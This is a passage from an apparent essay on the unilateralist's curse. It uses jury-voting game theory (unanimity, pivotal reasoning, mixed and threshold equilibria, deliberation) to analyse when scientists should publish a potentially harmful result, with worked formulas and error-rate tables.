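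A similar doubt about the other scientists greatly weakens the pivotal correction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that none of the other four has examined the result, in which case they all stay silent. A scientist with a good signal who assumes she is pivotal should then put the chance of benefit at about 45%, not 4%. If that 10% chance is instead 15%, her estimate rises to 52% and she should publish.

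### What carries over to acting alone

The scientist and the juror both consider only the cases in which their choice matters, and ask what the others must know in those cases. In a majority vote, these are the cases in which the others are evenly divided or nearly so, and if signals are equally accurate in both states, adding voters hardly changes what a voter learns from a tie. In a unilateralist situation, they are the cases in which nobody else will act, and each additional potential publisher who follows the naive rule makes this unanimous restraint stronger evidence.

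The scientists also cannot offset a reckless colleague, whereas the uninformed independents in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example cancel an 8-point partisan advantage by voting the other way. If one of the five scientists is willing to publish anything, the result will come out, and the other four cannot retract it.

A small private motive also has different effects in the two settings. Laslier and Weibull consider committee members who slightly dislike voting against their own beliefs. In a large enough committee, this dislike, however weak, outweighs the tiny chance of being pivotal, so everyone votes sincerely. This does little harm under majority rule, because Condorcet's theorem then applies and the chance of a wrong decision falls towards zero as the committee grows. The scientists' wish for credit can also outweigh a small chance of being pivotal, but they then return to the naive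 rule and, as a group, publish too much.

Abstaining from a vote also differs from staying silent about a result. In an election with many voters, an abstainer can count on others to decide. A scientist who holds back leaves the decision to her colleagues only if one of them publishes. If none does, the result stays unpublished, partly because of her silence.

Suppose there are only two scientists, and the first has no evidence beyond her prior belief that publication is 80% likely to help. The second may have examined the result, which would tell him whether publication helps. He will publish if he knows that it does, and otherwise do nothing. Count a beneficial publication as +1 and a harmful one as −1, as before. If the first scientist publishes, her expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If she stays silent, it is 0.8 multiplied by the chance that the second has examined the result. She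 should therefore stay silent only if that chance is above 75%.

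## What happens when a jury must be unanimous and each juror reasons this way?

When a jury can convict only by unanimous vote, one vote to acquit frees the defendant whatever the other jurors want, just as one scientist can publish whatever her colleagues want. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that jurors who assume their vote is pivotal will sometimes vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence, and that the jury can then convict more innocent people than it would under majority rule.

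### The jury and the scientists

In the model, a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of *n* jurors gets a private signal that is right with probability *p*, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the jurors' errors are independent. They vote simultaneously, without talking first. The jury convicts if all *n* vote to convict and otherwise acquits.

All the jurors want a conviction if the chance of guilt is above the same bar, *r*. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call it *q*, but *q* already stands for the scientists' bar for publishing. A bar of 90% means that the jurors consider a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

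Each part of this model has a counterpart among the scientists:

| In the jury room | Among the scientists |
|---|---|
| The defendant is guilty | Publication would do harm |
| The defendant is innocent | Publication would do good |
| A guilty signal | A bad impression of the result |
| An innocent signal | A good impression of the result |
| A vote to acquit | Publishing |
| A vote to convict | Staying silent |
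| Conviction | Nobody publishes |
| Convicting an innocent defendant | A beneficial result stays secret |
| Acquitting a guilty defendant | A harmful result gets out |
| *r*, the chance of guilt above which a juror wants a conviction | 1 − *q*, the chance of harm above which a scientist wants silence |

Informative voting corresponds to the naive rule. A juror who needs to be 90% sure of guilt corresponds to an actor who wants the step taken if it has more than a 10% chance of doing good. Convicting the innocent, the error in the paper's title, corresponds to nobody publishing a useful result. Acquitting the guilty corresponds to someone publishing a harmful one, which is the more important error for anyone worried about the unilateralist's curse.

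### Why jurors can't simply follow their signals

If the others vote informatively, a juror with an innocent signal is pivotal only when the other *n* − 1 all have guilty signals. By the scientist's formula, with guilt in place of benefit and the signals reversed, the chance of guilt is then

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^(n−2))

If the chance of guilt in the pivotal case exceeds *r*, a juror with an innocent signal should vote to convict, so informative voting is not an equilibrium. With twelve jurors whose signals are right 80% of the time, that chance is above 99.9999%, so a juror would follow her innocent signal only if she required even more certainty to convict. If jurors required 90% certainty, informative voting would fail even in a jury of four.

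The jurors can't all ignore their signals and vote to convict, either. If the others would vote to convict whatever their signals, their votes are no evidence of guilt, so a juror with an innocent signal should trust it.

The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with a guilty signal always vote to convict, and jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict with some probability *s*. A juror will leave her vote to chance only if she is indifferent between the two options. So *s* must be such that, given her innocent signal and everyone else's vote to convict, the chance of guilt is exactly *r*. Solving for it gives

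s = (p·x − (1−p)) / (p − (1−p)·x), where x = [(1−r)(1−p) / (r·p)]^(1/(n−1))

Here *x* is the rate at which a juror votes to convict innocent defendants, divided by her rate for guilty ones. With twelve jurors, signals that are 80% accurate and a bar of 90%, *x* is 0.72 and *s* is 58%. A juror who thinks the defendant is probably innocent therefore votes to convict more often than not. Overall, each juror votes to convict 92% of guilty defendants and 66% of innocent ones.

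In another equilibrium, every juror always votes to acquit, whatever the evidence, because no juror can change that verdict alone. The rule above gives the only equilibrium in which all jurors use the same rule and their votes depend on the evidence.

### Twelve jurors under four voting rules

In an example with a fixed number of jurors, Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity convicted the innocent more often than majority rule or any larger majority short of unanimity. The same thing happens with the twelve jurors above. In the following table, they play the equilibrium for each voting rule:

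| Votes needed to convict | Chance that a juror with an innocent signal votes to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 8 of 12 | 2% | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| 10 of 12 | 28% | 0.45% | 24.5% |
| 12 of 12 | 58% | 0.69% | 65.5% |

Raising the requirement from seven votes to eight reduces wrongful convictions and increases wrongful acquittals, as a lawyer would expect. Raising it further makes both errors more common. The more votes a conviction needs, the more readily each juror votes to convict, so each such vote is weaker evidence of guilt.

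Part of this pattern holds generally. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) proves that in the two-signal model, a convicted defendant is more likely to be innocent under unanimity than under any other rule that requires more than one vote beyond half. With twelve jurors, those are the rules requiring eight to eleven votes. The comparison with a bare majority depends on the numbers. With only six of the same jurors, unanimity convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants, while a rule requiring four votes convicts 1.7%.

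When a jury must be unanimous, pivotal reasoning improves its verdicts by the jurors' own standard, but only modestly. If all twelve jurors always followed their signals, they would convict only one innocent defendant in 244 million, but they would acquit 93% of the guilty. These jurors count each wrongful conviction as nine wrongful acquittals. With 1,000 guilty and 1,000 innocent defendants, the weighted error total is about 931 if jurors follow their signals and about 717 in the equilibrium where they reason about being pivotal. Under a seven-vote rule, it is about 55. Most of the damage therefore comes from giving every juror the power to acquit, and jurors who reason well can undo only a little of it.

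### Why a bigger jury doesn't help

Under majority rule, both errors fall towards zero as the jury grows. Under unanimity, Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that the errors approach these limits instead:

chance of convicting an innocent defendant → [(1−r)(1−p) / (r·p)]^(p/(2p−1))

chance of acquitting a guilty defendant → 1 − [(1−r)(1−p) / (r·p)]^((1−p)/(2p−1))

Suppose each juror's signal is correct 80% of the time, and jurors want to be at least 90% sure of guilt before they convict. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches 0.84%, and the chance of acquitting a guilty one approaches 69.7%. A jury of twelve is already close to these limits, and a jury of a hundred would convict 0.82% of innocent defendants and acquit 69% of guilty ones. If jurors want to be 99% sure instead, the limit for convicting the innocent falls to 0.03%, and the limit for acquitting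 the guilty rises to 86%.

A juror with an innocent signal must stay exactly indifferent between voting to convict and voting to acquit. For that, the other votes have to multiply the odds of guilt by 4 to cancel her own signal and by another 9 to bring her to 90%, or by 36 in total. The other jurors' unanimous vote to convict must therefore be 36 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, whether there are 11 of them or 999.

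If the other jurors' votes to convict were strong enough evidence to make a juror with an innocent signal prefer to convict, every such juror would vote to convict, and the votes would carry no information about guilt. So as the jury grows, each vote has to carry less information. In a jury of twelve, a juror is 1.39 times as likely to vote to convict a guilty defendant as an innocent one, but in a jury of a hundred, she is only 1.04 times as likely. A unanimous verdict from a thousand of these jurors is weaker evidence than three guilty signals, which would multiply the odds of guilt by 64.

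An innocent defendant's chance of conviction therefore stays at roughly 1/36 of a guilty defendant's, so it could vanish only if the jury also stopped convicting the guilty, which doesn't happen. Each juror becomes less likely to vote to acquit as the jury grows, but there are more jurors, and the two effects balance. In a very large jury, an innocent defendant gets about 4.8 votes to acquit on average and a guilty one about 1.2. By chance, 0.84% of the innocent and 30% of the guilty get no votes to acquit and are convicted.

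Requiring any fixed share of votes below 100% to convict avoids this problem. Duggan and Martinelli show that jurors then vote so that the expected share of votes to convict is above the required share if the defendant is guilty and below it if the defendant is innocent. With enough jurors, the actual share is almost certain to be on the same side, which makes the verdict correct.

These limits imply that if actors can each take a step alone and all make the pivotal correction, the chance of a harmful step levels off as actors are added, instead of approaching certainty as it does under the naive rule. But if the actors want the step taken whenever its chance of benefit is above 10%, the chance of a harmful step levels off at about 70%.

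The result doesn't depend on the jurors voting simultaneously. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a paper on laboratory juries, credits Dekel and Piccione (2000) with showing that the predictions also hold when jurors vote one after another. Under unanimity, a juror who votes last after hearing eleven votes to convict learns only what she would have assumed anyway. The result also doesn't depend on the jurors knowing how reliable their signals are. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* shows that the paradox persists when this reliability is ambiguous.

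### Does stronger evidence solve the problem?

Real evidence varies in strength, which a model with only two signals can't represent. In Duggan and Martinelli's model, each juror's signal is a number, and higher numbers are stronger evidence of guilt. In equilibrium, the jurors share a cutoff and vote to convict if their signal is above it. Unlike in the first model, nobody has to vote at random. A juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict unless that evidence is strong.

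As a unanimous jury grows, the cutoff moves towards the innocent end of the scale, until jurors vote to acquit only on the strongest possible evidence of innocence. The size of the remaining error depends on how strong that evidence can be. Duggan and Martinelli state the condition in terms of a signal's hazard rate, which is its probability density divided by the chance of a signal that points more strongly to guilt. The error never vanishes if the ratio of the hazard rate for innocent defendants to the rate for guilty ones stays within fixed bounds. At the innocent end of the scale, this ratio is how many times as likely the signal is when the defendant is innocent as when the defendant is guilty.

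Their second example shows that strong evidence of guilt does not help. Its signals follow exponential distributions, so evidence of guilt can be arbitrarily strong, while evidence of innocence has a maximum strength. Suppose the strongest possible evidence of innocence is four times as likely for an innocent defendant as for a guilty one, like the innocent signals above, and the bar is again 90%. A jury of any size then convicts 0.84% of innocent defendants and acquits 69.7% of guilty ones. The two-signal jury only approaches these figures as it grows.

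The errors do vanish as the jury grows if evidence of innocence can be arbitrarily strong. In a large enough jury, some juror will probably have near-proof that an innocent defendant is innocent, so the others can safely leave the acquittal to that juror.

For the scientists, evidence that publication would do good plays the role that evidence of innocence plays for the jury. A large group could avoid both errors if some members were likely to have near-proof of the benefit whenever it was real, because everyone else could stay silent and leave publication to them. Near-proof of harm doesn't have the same effect, because a scientist who is almost certain that the result is dangerous can only stay silent herself, and a colleague with a mildly good impression can still publish it. This seems unfortunate, since with many dangerous technologies it is probably easier to demonstrate a harm than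 to show that no serious harm exists.

### Hung juries

Feddersen told Kellogg Insight, in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the model is "not a claim about how people actually reason" and isn't enough to justify abolishing unanimous verdicts. He mentions that the paper leaves out deliberation, and it also leaves out hung juries.

According to Povilonis (2026), a law review article, 49 American states require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict in serious criminal cases. If the jurors can't agree, the jury is hung and the prosecution may get a retrial, so one juror who holds out for acquittal doesn't free the defendant.

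Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, found that the possibility of a mistrial can make it rational to vote nonstrategically. A juror's vote then matters in two situations. If all the others vote to convict, her vote to acquit turns a conviction into a mistrial. If they all vote to acquit, her vote to convict turns an acquittal into a mistrial. The first situation is strong evidence of guilt, and the second is equally strong evidence of innocence.

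Suppose a retrial would convict an innocent defendant as often as it would acquit a guilty one. The two situations then offset each other, and the juror should vote as she would if she were deciding alone. Informative voting is an equilibrium if the bar *r* is between 1 − *p* and *p*, or between 20% and 80% for 80% signals. Without mistrials, twelve jurors needed a bar above 99.9999%. The jurors with a 90% bar are still outside the range, because one guilty signal wouldn't persuade them.

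I don't think this reply gets very far without deliberation. If twelve jurors each followed an independent signal that was right 80% of the time, they would all agree in only about 7% of trials, and the rest would end in hung juries. Jurors at a retrial may also know that an earlier jury was hung, which is itself evidence. In *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, Kojima and Takagi (2010) prove that informative voting then can't be an equilibrium under any voting rule unless signals are equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants.

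In any case, the scientists have nothing like a mistrial. One publication settles the matter, so being pivotal only ever points in one direction.

### What if they talk first?

Coughlan's other change, letting the jurors communicate, makes a much bigger difference. He adds a nonbinding straw poll before the real vote. If all twelve jurors report their signals honestly, each then knows how many guilty signals there are. With a bar of 90%, they all want to convict if there are at least seven. They all vote the same way under any voting rule, so even a jury that must be unanimous convicts only 0.39% of the innocent and acquits 1.9% of the guilty, the same rates as under the seven-vote rule. On the earlier count, the jury's errors total 55 points, down from 717.

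Coughlan's jurors report truthfully if and only if their preferences are close enough, as Gerardi and Yariv (2006) explain in *Deliberative Voting*. In one of their examples, four jurors have signals that are right 75% of the time. Two jurors set the bar for conviction at 40% and the other two set it at 60%. If two of the four signals point to guilt, the chance of guilt is 50%, so the jurors disagree about whether to convict even when they share all their evidence.

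Suppose these four jurors hold a straw poll before a vote that must be unanimous, and all of them will vote to convict if the poll shows three guilty signals. A juror with the lower bar for conviction has an innocent signal. She can condition on her poll report being pivotal, just as she would with her vote. Her report matters only if exactly two of the others report guilty signals. In that case there are two guilty signals in all, which is enough for her to want a conviction, so she should falsely report a guilty signal.

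Gerardi and Yariv also prove more generally that, when jurors can communicate in any way before the vote, every voting rule except unanimity leads to the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. Under these rules, if the jurors agree on a verdict while they talk and then all vote for it, no single vote can change the result, so no juror gains by voting differently.

Unanimity allows only some of the outcomes that are possible under the other voting rules, because one juror can still block the verdict after the discussion. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* concludes that unanimity can support completely honest debate only if it is common knowledge that all the members have the same preferences in every case.

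The scientists are in the same position as the unanimous jury, and any one of them can still publish after they all agree to stay silent. A scientist who is keener on publication than the others also has a reason to exaggerate her good impression of it while they talk. If they share the same values and know it, discussion works well, and far better than having each of them guess what the others' silence would mean. If they suspect that their values differ, they can't fully trust what they hear or trust that the agreement will hold. Requiring even two of them to approve publication would solve the second problem, because no one could then break the agreement alone.

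## If everyone reasons this way, how cautious should each one be?

If her four colleagues follow the naive rule, the choice of the scientist with a good impression matters only when publication is about 96% likely to do harm, so she stays silent. But any colleague with a good impression can reason the same way and will also stay silent. If all four would stay silent whatever they thought of the result, she learns nothing about it from their silence. Her only evidence is then her own impression, which gives a 75% chance of benefit, so she should publish. Her colleagues can work this out too, and if they all go back to publishing on a good impression, she should stay silent again.

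This reasoning can go on forever, because each scientist's best rule depends on what the others do. She should always publish on a good impression if the others never publish, and never publish if the others always publish on a good impression, so neither rule is right when all five follow it. They need a symmetric equilibrium, a shared rule that is right for each scientist when the others follow it too. That rule lies somewhere between always publishing on a good impression and never publishing.

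### Where the reasoning settles

Suppose a colleague with a bad impression never publishes, and a colleague with a good impression publishes only some of the time. Our scientist has a good impression of 400 results, of which 300 are beneficial and 100 harmful. The table shows the results that none of her four colleagues publishes, because her choice is pivotal only for those.

| How often a colleague publishes on a good impression | Beneficial results left to her | Harmful results left to her | Chance of benefit when she is pivotal |
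|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 20% of the time | 157 | 81 | 66% |
| 43% of the time | 64 | 64 | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 15 | 46 | 25% |
| Always | 1 | 32 | 4% |

When her impression is good, she should publish if her colleagues seldom publish on their own good impressions, and hold back if they usually do. If they publish on about 43% of them, the results left to her are equally often beneficial and harmful, so she does equally well either way. If all five publish at that rate, then none of them can improve the outcome by doing anything else. When her impression is bad, the chance of benefit in the pivotal case would be only 10%, so she is also right never to publish.

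To get the general formula, let *a* be the probability that an actor with a good signal acts. One colleague does nothing with probability 1 − *pa* if the step is beneficial and 1 − (1−*p*)*a* if it is harmful. With an even prior, the actor's own good signal puts the odds of benefit at *p* to 1 − *p*, and the inaction of each of the *n* − 1 others then lowers them. She is indifferent when the result equals the odds at her bar *q*:

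[p/(1−p)] × [(1−pa) / (1−(1−p)a)]^(n−1) = q/(1−q)

Rearranging and taking the (*n* − 1)th root gives

1 − (1−p)a = A(1 − pa), where A = [(1−q)p / (q(1−p))]^(1/(n−1))

and therefore

a = (A − 1) / (pA − (1−p))

Each colleague must be *A* times as likely to stay silent about a harmful result as about a beneficial one. With five scientists, *A* is the fourth root of 3, or about 1.32, because the silence of four colleagues has to cancel one good signal, which multiplies the odds of benefit by 3. Putting 1.32 into the last line gives a publishing rate of 43% of good impressions. With fifteen scientists, the silence of fourteen colleagues cancels the signal, so *A* is only 1.08 and the rate falls to about 15%. In a large group the rate is roughly 2.2 divided by the number of actors. The calculation is the jury formula with the roles reversed.

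If the formula gives a number above 1, everyone should act on every good signal. If it gives a number below 0, nobody should ever act. Five scientists who require at least a 10% chance of benefit should publish on 88% of their good impressions. That rate falls to 12% if they require a 70% chance, and to zero at 75%. If they require less than a 1 in 28 chance (the 4% in the last row of the table), they should publish on every good impression.

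Accuracy matters less than one might expect. If colleagues follow the naive rule, supposing that she is pivotal lowers a good judge's confidence much more than a poor one's. In equilibrium, though, better judges publish slightly more. With five scientists and a 50% bar, each publishes after a favourable signal 40% of the time if signals are right 60% of the time, 50% if they are right 90% of the time, and 69% if they are right 99% of the time. Silence from more accurate colleagues is more informative, but her own signal is also more accurate, and silence is less informative when colleagues often hold back despite favourable signals.

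### What could publishing 43% of the time mean?

Taken literally, this means that a scientist with a good impression shuffles seven cards, three of them marked, and publishes if she draws a marked one. This works because a beneficial result typically makes a good impression on three or four scientists, at least one of whom will probably draw a marked card, while a harmful result typically makes a good impression on only one, who probably won't. A note in the 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues describes a similar case with a light that shows green or red and is right 75% of the time when green. Several actors who always go ahead on green do worse than actors who do so only some of the time, and the more actors there are, the less often each should go ahead on green.

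The 43% can describe a scientist's uncertainty about whether her colleagues will publish, if their decisions depend on things she can't see, such as a reluctant co-author or a busy month. Her choice depends on how likely they are to publish, so nobody has to choose at random, which would be hard to defend when the paper is dangerous.

Duggan and Martinelli make this precise for juries. They replace the single innocent signal with a range of numbers from 0 to 1 that are all equally strong evidence of innocence. Jurors whose number is in the lower part of the range vote to acquit and the rest vote to convict, so nobody randomizes but the votes are as unpredictable as before. Game theorists call this a purification of the randomized equilibrium. Any part of the range would do, as long as it is the right size. The scientists could use the calendar, with each publishing only if her good impression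 formed in the first thirteen days of a month, but they would need to form their impressions on unrelated dates. If all five examined the result on the same day, those with good impressions would all publish or all hold back, so the group would follow the naive rule on thirteen days a month.

Using the calendar is arbitrary because it has nothing to do with the merits of the result. Real impressions differ in strength, so a scientist who means to act on fewer than half of her good impressions should pick the strongest ones, using a threshold instead of the cards.

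### A threshold for evidence that comes in degrees

In Bostrom and colleagues' bell-curve model, true values and errors both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose every actor goes ahead if her estimate is above the same threshold *T*. How high should *T* be?

Imagine that everyone raises the threshold by a tiny amount. This changes the outcome only when one actor's estimate falls in the narrow gap between the old threshold and the new one and everybody else's estimate is below it. If the steps in those cases are harmful on average, it is better to raise the threshold. If they are beneficial on average, it is better to lower it. At the best shared threshold they must therefore average zero:

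expected value, given that my estimate equals T and all the others are below T, = 0

This is also what an actor asks when her estimate is exactly at the threshold and she supposes that she is pivotal. If the answer is zero, she is indifferent, while an actor with a higher estimate prefers to go ahead and one with a lower estimate prefers not to. The threshold that is best for the group is therefore also one that each member wants to follow after correcting for being pivotal.

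The same thing follows from the mathematics. Write φ for the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) for the chance of a value below *x*. If the true value is *v*, all *n* estimates fall below *T* with probability Φ(*T*−*v*)ⁿ, and otherwise somebody acts. The group's expected payoff is therefore

W(T) = ∫ v φ(v) [1 − Φ(T−v)^n] dv

and its derivative is

W′(T) = −n ∫ v φ(v) φ(T−v) Φ(T−v)^(n−1) dv

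In the second integral, φ(*T*−*v*) is the probability density of one estimate at *T*, and Φ(*T*−*v*)^(*n*−1) is the probability that all the others are below it. So the integral is zero exactly when the expected value in the pivotal case is zero.

Suppose two actors use the same threshold. In this model, an actor should halve her estimate when she considers it alone. If the threshold is 0, an actor exactly at it expects a value of 0 from her own evidence, but −0.33 after supposing that the other's estimate is below 0, so the threshold is too low. If the threshold is 1, she expects 0.5 from her own evidence and still 0.27 after supposing that the other's estimate is below 1, so the threshold is too high. At 0.54, she expects 0.27 from her own evidence and 0 after supposing that the other's estimate is below 0.54, so this is the right threshold.

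Bostrom and colleagues report a threshold of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The table below adds other group sizes, the randomized rule for actors with 75% signals and a 50% bar, and the average size of the largest of *n* errors.

| Number of actors | Share of good signals to act on (two-signal model) | Threshold *T* (bell-curve model) | Average of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
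| 2 | 100% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 53% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 43% | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 22% | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 11% | 1.84 | 1.87 |

With five actors, an estimate must exceed 1.13, and about 42% of positive estimates do, close to the 43% in the two-signal model. Going from one actor to five raises the threshold by more than going from five to twenty.

The last two columns are close because the best threshold changes little with how much true values vary. If they varied enormously, so that the actors knew almost nothing about a step before estimating it, the best threshold would equal the average of the largest error exactly. If they hardly varied, the threshold for five actors would still be about 1.06. So as long as benefit and harm are about equally likely beforehand, actors who know their number and the typical size of their errors can subtract from their estimate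 the amount by which the most optimistic of them typically overshoots, and go ahead if the result is positive. An oil company makes the same subtraction when it expects its winning estimate to be $1.16 million too high.

This is a much milder correction than a lone careful actor needs among naive ones. Earlier, a scientist with an estimate of 2 had to expect a value of about −0.3 if her four naive colleagues all stayed silent. If her colleagues instead use a threshold of 1.13, their silence is compatible with moderately good estimates, so she should expect about +0.25 and publish.

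Duggan and Martinelli prove, without assuming a bell curve, that there is exactly one cutoff that all jurors can share in an equilibrium where their votes depend on the evidence. They assume that higher signals are never weaker evidence of guilt, and that some signals are strong enough to settle the matter for a juror deciding alone.

### Why nobody gains by leaving the best shared rule

The best shared rule is an equilibrium in many settings besides the threshold model. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, derived this for voters with common preferences from simple properties of games in which everyone wants the same thing. Armstrong's theorem is the version for unilateralist situations.

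If a group with a single goal follows the best of all possible plans, no member can improve on it by changing only her own part, because that would produce a plan better than the best one. But the best shared rule is only the best of the plans in which everyone does the same thing. A scientist who departs from it alone creates a plan in which people do different things, and the argument so far doesn't rule out that this plan is better.

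The case of the five scientists illustrates the proof. Suppose they all publish on 20% of their good impressions. If one of them raises her rate to 21%, the group's expected payoff rises by about 0.0009. If she raises it to 100%, a change 80 times as large, the payoff rises by 80 times as much, or about 0.075. The gain is proportional to the change because her rate matters only if nobody else publishes, and she can't alter the chance of that. So if a large change by one person helps, a tiny one in the same direction helps too.

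If all five raise their rates from 20% to 21%, the payoff rises by about 0.0046, almost five times as much as when one does it alone. The gain falls slightly short of five times because two of them might change their decisions about the same result, but with such small changes that rarely happens. So whenever one scientist could gain by departing from the shared rule alone, all five could gain by moving a little in the same direction together. This means nobody can gain by departing alone from the best shared rule.

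The argument uses only tiny joint changes, so it also covers a shared rule that is better than all similar rules but not necessarily the best overall. Armstrong proves it in that form. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, extend the result to any game with a common payoff. Their main application is teams of AI systems that share one learned policy. They also show that if the players' payoffs differ by small amounts, nobody can gain more than a fixed multiple of those differences by leaving the rule. The result therefore still holds approximately for scientists with slightly different values, though the multiple depends on the game and could be large.

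According to McLennan, jury theorems that assume naive voting "automatically" have versions for sophisticated voters. If some simple rule leads a group to good decisions, the best shared rule is at least as good, and it is an equilibrium. So the scientists have at least one equilibrium that does no worse than either the naive rule or universal silence.

### How firmly does the rule hold?

If her colleagues follow the 43% rule, a scientist with a good impression is pivotal for as many harmful results as beneficial ones, and the group's expected payoff is the same whether she publishes always, never or half the time. Armstrong proves as a corollary that whenever the best shared rule leaves some decision to chance, the equilibrium is weak, and one actor can change all her randomized decisions without affecting the expected result. Even a slight wish for credit would therefore be enough to make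 a scientist publish on every good impression.

One such scientist does no harm on average if the other four don't react, but two or more such scientists do. Emmons and colleagues illustrate the problem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If the taxis must follow the same rule, each should toss a coin, which gives 1.5 on average, and neither can raise that average by changing its own rule. But if one taxi is even slightly more likely to serve the group going home, the other should always serve the group going to work. They prove that in a broad class of games, small joint changes can improve on the best shared rule whenever that rule involves randomizing. In 36% to 60% of the randomly generated games they tested, depending on the size of the game,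 the best shared solution they found involved randomizing.

The scientists are in the same position as the taxis. Suppose one of them starts publishing on every good impression, and the others know it. For each of the others with a good impression, the chance of benefit when she is pivotal falls from 50% to 30%, so she should stop publishing. If one of them instead gives up publishing altogether, that chance rises to 57%, and the others should publish on every good impression.

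Once people may play different roles, the group can also do better. Armstrong calls this plausible, and it holds in the scientists' case. If all five follow the 43% rule, their expected payoff is about 0.21 per result. If they name one scientist to decide and the other four always stay silent, it is 0.25, and no assignment of roles beats that as long as they can't share their impressions. The single scientist does better because she uses all of her evidence, while under the 43% rule each of the five discards more than half of theirs.

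This comparison changes when evidence comes in degrees. In the bell-curve model, five actors with a threshold of 1.13 get an expected payoff of about 0.33, and a single decider gets 0.28. The threshold does better because anyone with very strong evidence can act on it, while a single decider can't use the other four actors' evidence. Bostrom and colleagues compare the same two rules, with the tallest actor as the decider, and find that the tallest actor does nearly as well as the threshold.

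The threshold rule is also more stable. Duggan and Martinelli show that when every higher signal is stronger evidence, only a juror whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, which has probability zero, and every other juror strictly prefers to follow the rule. In the bell-curve model with five actors, small differences between people don't grow as they do with the taxis, because raising one person's threshold slightly and lowering another's by the same amount makes the group worse off. The threshold rule is probably closer to real decisions than the 43% rule, since people seldom hold evidence of exactly one strength.

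### The other equilibria

Besides the best shared rule, there is another equilibrium, in which all five scientists publish whatever their impressions. None of them can change the outcome by holding back, just as no juror can change the verdict when conviction must be unanimous and the others always vote to acquit. This equilibrium exists for any group of two or more, but it is a bad one because it ignores all the evidence. It is also fragile, because if there is any chance that the other four will all fail to publish for some unrelated reason, a scientist with a bad impression should stay silent.

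Universal silence is an equilibrium only if a single good impression isn't enough to meet the bar. With 75% signals and a 50% bar, one is enough, so anyone with a good impression would break the silence.

There are also equilibria with unequal roles, in which one or two particular scientists publish on every good impression and the rest never publish. Either kind would be better for the five than the 43% rule. But there are five ways to choose one decider and ten ways to choose two, and scientists who can't communicate have no way to settle on the same choice. If each thinks she is a decider, they all follow the naive rule, and if each thinks somebody else is, nobody ever publishes. By contrast, identical people thinking alone can all arrive at the shared rule, which is Armstrong's reason for looking for one.

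With higher stakes, total restraint does become an equilibrium. Suppose a harmful publication is four times as bad as a beneficial one is good, so that publishing is worthwhile only above 80% confidence that it is beneficial. A single good impression doesn't justify that much confidence. Under the naive rule, the pivotal correction and the best shared rule, every scientist then stays silent, even if all five have good impressions. If they could pool those impressions, the odds would be 243 to 1 that publication is beneficial.

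## How much harm does the correction prevent, and at what cost?

A group that publishes fewer harmful results by being more cautious will also keep some beneficial ones secret. To judge a rule, we therefore need to know how often the group publishes a harmful result and how often it misses a beneficial one. If the two kinds of result are equally common, the average of these rates is the group's overall chance of being wrong. Here are the rates for the five scientists, whose impressions are right 75% of the time:

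| Rule | Harmful results published | Beneficial results missed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 76% | 0.1% | 38% |
| All five make the pivotal correction | 43% | 14% | 29% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two of the five must approve | 37% | 2% | 19% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the five examine 1,000 harmful and 1,000 beneficial results. If they all switch from the naive rule to the pivotal correction, they publish 433 harmful results instead of 763, and miss 144 beneficial ones instead of 1. The correction prevents 330 harmful publications but loses 143 beneficial ones, which is a net gain when harm and benefit are equally large. About a third of the results they publish are still harmful.

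Bostrom and colleagues say that a policy lifts the curse if a group that follows it can expect to take neither too many steps nor too few. By that definition, the correction lifts the curse only partly. Half of the results are worth publishing, but the naive group publishes 88% of all results and the correcting group publishes 64%. A stricter policy would lower that share, but the group would lose more in benefits than it gained by preventing further harm.

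### What a second opinion is worth

The five scientists would be wrong less often if they chose one of them beforehand to decide alone. When all five assess the result, the group is wrong 29% of the time, while any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time.

Requiring one colleague to agree would help even more. If two of the five must approve, and each goes by her own impression, the group publishes 37% of harmful results instead of 76%, and misses only 2% of beneficial ones. This is because a harmful result is less likely to make a good impression on two scientists than on one.

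Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares a polyarchy, where either of two units can approve a project, with a hierarchy, where both must. If each unit judges as well as the scientists do, the polyarchy accepts 44% of bad projects and rejects 6% of good ones, while the hierarchy accepts 6% of bad projects and rejects 44% of good ones. Both are wrong 25% of the time if half the projects are bad. The better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do.

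The arrangements also differ in how much work they take. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) points out that a hierarchy with *n* levels accepts a project only if *n* people approve it, just like a committee of *n* that must be unanimous. But the cost of evaluation can be very different, because people in a hierarchy decide one after another and can drop a project at the first rejection. For the scientists, a single decider examines the result once, while a majority vote takes at least three examinations and some way of counting votes.

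Majority vote is by far the best rule in the table, but its 10% figure assumes that everyone accepts the outcome. If one scientist votes and then publishes anyway whenever her own impression is good, the group publishes 29% of harmful results. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in which a nation wants a vote on a geoengineering project but plans to go ahead whatever the outcome. They suggest that the other nations might fairly exclude that nation.

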